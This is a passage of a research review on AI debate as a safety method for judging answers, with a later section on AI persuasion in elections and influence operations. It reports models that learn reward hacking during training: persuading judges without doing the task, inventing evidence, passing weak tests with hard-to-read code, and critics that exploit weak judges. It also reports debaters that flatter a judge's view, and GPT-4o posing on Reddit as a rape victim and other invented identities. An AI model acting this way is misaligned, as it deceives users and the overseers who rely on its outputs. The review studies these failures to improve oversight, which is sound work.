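In consultancy, where a lone AI advises the participant, participants were more responsive to the truth but were often persuaded of wrong answers too. Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of participants who had started out wrong to switch, while consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of participants who had started out right.

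Debate mainly helped people keep correct answers they already had. Among people who began with a correct answer but little confidence in it, 12% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after a consultancy. People who began with a wrong answer corrected it about as often under either protocol, so debate made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just harder to persuade.

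Participants were still overconfident after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so participants did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after consultancy.

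*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a larger study from October 2026, used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. In its experiments, 507 people in five groups judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words. Among people who read a debate and then judged the same statements again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

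These figures make debate look more effective than the evidence supports. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the published percentages, it had about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing or the consultancy group's 48.8%. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose as well. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is unlikely to be luck. Debate probably helps people on questions like these, though they still answer about two in five wrong.

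A final group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, nearly the same as for people who answered the question they had read about, but this too could have been due to chance.

### Model judges

The same debates helped most language models less. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers hadn't instructed them to hold any particular belief.

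| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | No |

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little except lead them to abandon a correct one. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, ended with accuracy close to chance. Five of the six models were still more accurate than people after debate. The study is therefore better evidence that debate adds little when the judge already knows the subject than that models make worse judges.

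*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account of when a model judge benefits from debate. In its version of debate, a strong model solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge then rules whether the solution is correct. The researchers used programming contest problems and visual logic puzzles so that they could check every answer. In the comparison protocol, the judge received the defence without a response from a critic.

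They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A judge that approves everything gets a low score even if most solutions are right. For correct verdicts, the table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself rather than summarising what the speakers had said.

| Debaters and judge | Gain in score from the critic (points) | Judge checked the solution itself: without critic → with critic |
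|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, judged by gpt-oss 20B | 1.4, within chance | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | −0.2, within chance | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The gpt-oss judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony to report.

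Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is a better tradeoff than in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a critic who agrees with a correct solution doesn't have to invent an objection. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from further rounds of rebuttal.

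Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. But Elasky and colleagues' condition also fits the earlier results. Khan and colleagues' debaters knew something the judge didn't and could prove it with a quotation. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tests, the judge was a copy of the debaters, so it had no better critic to learn from.

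### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote can correct some of them. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting helps only when the judges are already more accurate than chance.

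The human results in the October 2026 study follow this pattern. When the researchers later grouped people's separate judgements and counted votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with one another. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

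Discussion among copies of one model could lead judges away from the right answer. The researchers instructed some judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one, then had panels of three discuss the debate. A judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. The gap was similar in panels of seven. When the researchers required a unanimous decision, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

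This could mean that wrong positions are more persuasive, which would count against the bet on honesty. But the pattern reversed in panels of different models, where minority judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. The false beliefs also came from the researchers' instructions, and the model may have followed some instructions more consistently than others. The safer conclusion for both kinds of panel is that judges in the minority tend to conform. In the three-copy panels, they changed their answers three times as often as judges in the majority, so a shared error is hard for one dissenter to correct.

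### Arguing for what one believes

In nearly all these experiments, "lying" means defending an answer that the researchers know to be wrong. A debater that mistakenly believes the wrong answer isn't lying, and may defend it just as well as its opponent defends the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore tested whether models argue better for what they believe, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). They used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and treated a position as a model's belief if the model kept choosing it when they repeated and reworded the question.

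All four models won more debates when they argued for their own position. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' own positions, it rated the arguments against those positions as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues think the first result supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more elaborate work.

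A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' opinions. On a given question, it chose the same side in about 85% of debates, regardless of who was arguing or how well. If models trained on similar text tend to hold similar views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief too. That would also explain how the less impressive arguments could win.

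When the models could choose a side and read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side, seemingly because agreeing with the judge was an advantage. Honest debate needs at least one speaker who will tell the judge something unwelcome, and these models didn't do that reliably. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, so a fair debate needs both sides to speak at once or swap their order.

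### When a second side protects the judge

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Voters and shoppers who talk to a chatbot therefore normally face the protocol that protects judges least. They could ask the same chatbot to argue the other side, but that opponent would have no incentive to win.

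An opponent is most useful when it can find the flaw and show the judge evidence the judge can check, such as a quotation or an input that makes a program fail, though the judge still has to check it. An opponent helps much less if the flaw is lost in a long argument, the judge can't open the source used as evidence, or the judge would have spotted the error anyway.

Judges may do better when they have less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a procedure in which two models work together to find the exact point on which they disagree, then put only that point to the judge. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. But the procedure works only if both models expose the weak point in their own case, whereas debate is meant to work even if one of them doesn't.

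Whether debate keeps protecting judges as models improve depends on which rating, E_R or E_W, grows faster. E_R grew faster in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judge, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on questions without a hidden text. Neither study includes a model released after 2024. Elasky and colleagues note earlier evidence that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger in the long run.

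The debaters in all of these experiments followed prompts and had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. A debater that learns from thousands of verdicts can find a judge's blind spots by trial and error, much as the liars in the digit game found the eights and nines.

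## Experiments that train models to convince a judge

Prompting can only bring out arguments that a model is already fairly likely to produce. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to give the kinds of answers that a judge scores highly. After thousands of rounds, the model may routinely do something it almost never did at the start.

A model trained to win a judge's approval can raise its score either by being right more often or by getting more of its wrong answers approved. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and the judge approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, or 62.5% overall. If the model improves until it is right 60% of the time, approval rises to 69%. If it is still right only half the time but learns to get 60% of its wrong answers approved, approval rises to 77.5%. Researchers call the second case *reward hacking*,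 which means raising the training score without doing the task better. The judge usually stays the same throughout training, so the model can become more persuasive while the judge gets no better at detecting manipulation.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback has this effect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People are too slow to score every answer during training, so the researchers used substitutes for human scores. A reward model predicted how people would rate the answers about stories. The reward for programs depended on passing two simple tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

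Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers could consult the text and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students could run the code and had ten minutes per program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers evaluators accepted |
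|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct, if at all. In one of the story settings, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

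The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy. A probe had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance here, perhaps because these models didn't internally represent their answers as wrong.

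In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They found that the original code had cut each story to a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

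They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna's team would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from the original team, who argue that training software often shortens texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check long sources either.

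The criticism of the story experiment is convincing. A model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by sounding right, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions the model could have answered. It still reasonably represents training on problems too hard for both the model and its judge. The criticism does less to weaken the programming result, though nobody has repeated that experiment with the faults fixed.

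### Stronger judges

Developers can also use a language model as the judge, which is much faster than asking people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges prevent reward hacking on open-ended requests. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate those scores. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

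Some judges gave a score without reasoning first. Models trained against these judges eventually earned close to perfect scores from them, while the models' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The most successful model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to persuade judges to give it high marks without doing what the user asked. The researchers discovered this when they read its answers. Until then, the reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, because marks from gpt-oss-120b rose too. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the pattern didn't help. The model also did well on a public benchmark, where the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

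That model had only 8 billion parameters, yet training taught it to fool much larger ones. Engels and colleagues' calculations, by contrast, link a model's skill at deception to its general ability. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also predicted poorly how well it would hold up. The best judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely as the best one with reasoning (0.88 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the two had very different effects in training.

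### Adding a critic

Debate offers another way to protect a judge, by training a critic alongside the model that answers the questions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about stories and assigned them the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, let the model choose its own answer and tested whether a critic stopped it from exploiting the judge. Each round of training worked as follows:

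1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solves a competition mathematics problem. The judge can't read its private reasoning, only the solution.
2. The same model, now in the role of critic, reads the solution and argues against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
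4. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison where they based the model's rewards on them. In another comparison, they trained the model with no critic. At the start, the model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, but it soon solved more.

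### How the researchers scored the judge

A judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when most solutions are right, so Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge approves TP correct solutions and FP incorrect ones, and it rejects TN incorrect solutions and FN correct ones. The made-up example below shows what happens when a solver learns to get the judge to approve more incorrect solutions.

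| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 70 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Solver's reward | 75% | 90% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.73 | 0.19 |

### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The solver's accuracy rose at first, then declined. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text meant to sway the judge rather than solve the problem. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

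With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the right answers. That percentage is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences and the researchers did only one training run on the right answers. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

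Stability probably matters more than the two extra points. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if further training does little harm. But some of the stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learned just as slowly without a critic might also have taken longer to exploit the judge.

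Two further experiments suggest that the critic did more than delay the solver's exploitation of the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to very short verdicts, the solver exploited it sooner. Adding a critic made the weakened judge harder to exploit, and letting the solver reply to the critic made it harder still. With that extra round, accuracy was nearly as high as with the ordinary judge and a critic.

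In the other experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as usual, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. This fits Irving and colleagues' bet that honesty has an advantage. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a habit of deceiving.

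### The critic also learns to persuade

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same research, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The DeepMind researchers think a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. The word limit prevented this, but it may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

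Even with the limit, the critic conceded less and less often. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. They accept that it may lie because they discard it after training and keep only the solver. That makes sense if the aim is a more accurate solver, but a critic used to warn people about bad answers would also need to be able to confirm good ones.

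The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it to do so, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its votes too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. In either case, an AI that detects an error may still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it.

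Another result suggests why models can improve faster at persuasion than at solving problems during training. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, training on right answers carried over much less well to new problems, while skill at winning the judge's approval suffered less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same kinds of mistake on every question, while each problem calls for its own mathematics. A trick that works on one question can then earn rewards on thousands of others.

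### A less encouraging experiment

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* and found that the critic made the judge worse. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic on easier mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge.

Training with a critic improved the solver's accuracy more than training without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the version with four turns, the critic agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. When the judge was a stronger model, the same one used for the debaters, the critic took longer to sway it.

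The solver probably kept improving because training compared its attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later approves only 20% and 5%. It now rejects most right solutions, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Training can therefore improve the solver even while the judge's verdicts become nearly useless to anyone reading them.

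Wells and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising criticisms that the solver can show to be baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues attribute it instead to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, which Kenton and colleagues think led Wells and colleagues to limit how much it could reason. The DeepMind model still had more to learn about both mathematics and criticising solutions.

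The difference in length may matter at least as much. Wells and colleagues' critic could write up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) per turn, several times DeepMind's limit, and DeepMind's own critic dominated when it had no limit. So the two studies may not conflict much, since both found that a trained critic exploits a weak judge when the critic can write enough, and that the solver can still benefit. Wells and colleagues trained each version only once, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from their results.

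The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes a test that takes less compute because it replaces training with selection. A model writes many solutions to each problem, and the researchers select the ones a judge scores highest. On coding problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, and selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, critics that didn't learn during training were no better than no critic. Selection within one problem can't reveal a trick that a solver learns on one problem and reuses on the next, so an untrained critic may look more adequate in Arcadia Alignment's test than it would be in a long training run.

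### Training the judge as well

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents it. One remedy is to keep training the judge too. *Cooper* (2025) updates the judge and the model together, and reports that this counters reward hacking. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a model writes convincing proofs in two roles. In one it defends another model's answer, whether or not that answer is right, and in the other it defends an answer known to be wrong. The judge learns to tell proofs of right answers from proofs of wrong ones, whichever role produced them.

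Both methods depend on known answers. The judge in *Cooper* compares each solution with a reference answer, and the judge in the proof game learns from labels based on the truth. Someone has to know that a convincing answer is false to correct a judge that accepted it. People could do this for a small number of cases, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted almost half of the wrong programs after the model was trained.

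Perfect labels might not be necessary, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a few mistaken verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns. The paper also identifies cases in which debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both players in prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The estimator, which assigns a probability to each smaller claim, learned from a stronger model's verdicts on whether the claims were true. The debates still failed to produce truthful reasoning. Either the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or the exchange stopped conveying anything useful. Guan and Hou conclude that players trained this way don't reliably find the honest strategies the theory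 assumes. But their models had only 1 billion parameters and were trained for at most 100 rounds, so more capable models might do better.

### Questions with no checkable answer

Mathematics is a favourable test for debate because a critic can point to a wrong line and the judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible argument when the question concerns values or open-ended research. In selling and campaigning, the goal is to win the audience's approval, and *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models optimised for this became more successful but less aligned.

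These are also the questions for which developers most need a judge, since they could train directly on the right answers if they had them. Without those answers, they can't tell whether a critic is helping the judge stay accurate or has started to exploit it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such questions by training small models and using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues' results show how this could go wrong. In their work, gpt-oss-120b played that role, and the scores it gave rose as the answers became useless. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers. Reading worked because the answers plainly failed to do what users had asked. It would work less well on a program that looks fine and passes every test its reader thinks to run.

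## Evidence from campaigns, platforms and influence operations

In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for evidence that campaigns and propagandists were using AI to change minds in elections and on social media, and found almost none, even though AI persuaders beat champion debaters in experiments.

### Why a strong persuader might have little effect

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants sign up, give their attention to a long conversation and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. People who agree to take part may also hold their opinions loosely. A door-to-door canvasser, by contrast, has to get people to listen before making any argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting attention the difficult part.

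Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between the median person's and the median professional's. This guess is consistent with AI beating experts in text chats, because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes winning attention, building relationships and starting ideologies. A good salesperson finds customers, gets meetings with them and keeps their trust for years, and a 14-minute chat with a volunteer tests very little of that.

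The ranking is a judgement, and Linch gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to the experiments. If AI does have influence but it is hard to see, the ranking is too low.

There may also be a limit to how much people can be persuaded. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in Science, reports sociologist Robb Willer's view that people have practised persuasion for thousands of years and may already be near that limit. If so, persuaders would soon reach the upper plateau in Engels and colleagues' curve.

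### Where the 73 conversations come from

The same summary repeats a figure from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which examines what it would cost a campaign to persuade voters by chatbot. Researchers offered about 8,000 people a dollar to talk politics with an AI, and only 73 got as far as a second message.

Two sets of adverts on Meta's platforms invited people to chat with a bot. The first offered no payment, cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. The second offered $1, and of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

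Only 1.2% of the people who saw this advert wrote anything to the chatbot. Most people scroll past most adverts, so the figure is poor evidence of how many would refuse a direct invitation from a canvasser or a friend. It is better evidence of the response rate a campaign could expect from buying similar adverts.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one person. In their survey experiment, a chatbot's effect on support for an immigration policy was about 5 percentage points a month later, so they assumed that persuading one person would take 20 conversations.

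| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Lasting effect assumed (points) | Cost per person won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's price advantage depends on assumptions that favour it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the YouTube advert would cost about $7 for each person it persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots.

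Getting many people to chat is a further problem. Chen and colleagues calculated that if half of all American adults saw the Meta advert, about 1.1 million of them would chat and 57,000 would change their minds. Better models would increase only the number who change their minds. If a newer chatbot had twice the lasting effect, the cost per person persuaded would fall from $53 to about $26, but about 99% of viewers would still ignore the advert.

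### Experiments during real elections

In 2025, Nature published experiments run during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that a short conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advert, which would put the advert at about 1 point. *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, from Particle.news, reports larger shifts in Canada and Poland.

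A smaller American experiment, on whether to legalise psychedelics, found shifts of 10 to 14 points. Smithsonian magazine compares these with about 4.5 points for a professional video advert on a policy issue. The larger shifts on psychedelics fit the sceptics' view that settled opinions are harder to move, since most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris but much less about psychedelics.

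These results weaken the objection that AI can change minds only on subjects nobody cares about. They don't address the objection about attention, because the participants had signed up for a study and the researchers gave them a chatbot to talk to.

In Scientific American, the political scientist Ethan Porter welcomed the finding that people don't simply reject facts that conflict with their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies cautioned in the same article that apparent facts, accurate or not, sway people.

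### Adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily in the November 2026 midterms, mostly to make adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 of these adverts by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). According to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), final spending was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts.

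Tadepalli argues that if these adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that campaigns admitted the adverts weren't very effective.

The election result is weaker evidence than it looks. Advertising in the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made adverts accounted for less than 3% of it. Even if they had been twice as effective per dollar as ordinary adverts, the effect would have been like buying less than 3% more advertising. Nobody could detect an effect that small within a four-point polling error. Polls would also have already picked up any voters the adverts won over early in the campaign.

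An advert made with AI isn't necessarily an example of AI persuasion. A consultant may write the script and use AI only to replace stock footage, whereas the experiments tested a model that chose its own arguments and answered objections.

By mid-October, the Wesleyan researchers' list had grown to 220 adverts (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI videos carried no notice that AI had helped to make them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). One reason is that disclosure rules differ from state to state (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

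The true share without a notice is probably higher, because an advert that hides its use of AI well may never be added to the list. But a missing label doesn't make an advert deceptive. The videos ranged from harmless background scenes to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, and only the monologue attributes false words to someone. And in experiments, labels that only identify AI as the source haven't made messages less persuasive.

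### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters, which more closely resembled the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the bots because they could reach more people than his staff. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and are sometimes used to persuade them.

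Here too, few voters gave the messages much attention. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business said that voters find campaign texts annoying and that AI won't change this.

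Still, a reply rate doesn't measure persuasion. If 5% of those 1,700 people changed their vote, the campaign would gain 85 votes per 100,000 texts. That is a tiny effect, though perhaps worthwhile in a close race if each conversation costs a few cents. Chen and colleagues cite field experiments in which real-world persuasion often had minimal effects, so a chatbot could match a professional canvasser without noticeably affecting an election.

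A campaign could test whether its chatbot changes votes by choosing at random which neighbourhoods get it and comparing their votes with the rest. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether voters who talked to the chatbot for an hour changed their minds or already agreed with the candidate.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

One experiment tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory, without anyone's consent. Researchers from the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post replies from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users by this measure.

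OpenAI had already tried a safer version, in which GPT-4o wrote arguments similar to those on the forum and paid contractors rated them. The ratings put the model at about the 78th percentile. Linch suggests that controlled tests may therefore understate what models can do. Alternatively, ratings may be a poor guide. Chen and colleagues point to research showing that how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how much it actually persuades people.

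The two versions also differed in honesty, because on Reddit the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers can't weigh such claims like ordinary arguments, since personal experience is hard to dispute and questioning it seems rude. Some of the AI's success may have come from these invented identities rather than better reasoning.

The experiment was a serious breach of research ethics. The researchers deceived people about painful subjects without giving them a chance to refuse. After a backlash, they abandoned plans to publish, so the result never received the scrutiny a published study gets.

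Linch thinks the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow ethical rules either. That is fair, but the setting made persuasion easier because people on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The experiment shows that AI can persuade real people who are already listening, but not how many people elsewhere would listen.

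### Russian and Iranian operations

Governments have more money and fewer scruples than university researchers, so their covert campaigns are a natural place to look for effects. OpenAI has been reporting on operations that use ChatGPT since 2024. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the company's first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's material spreads. Some operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

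OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a more successful operation. Russian operators ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put this operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted in that category. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

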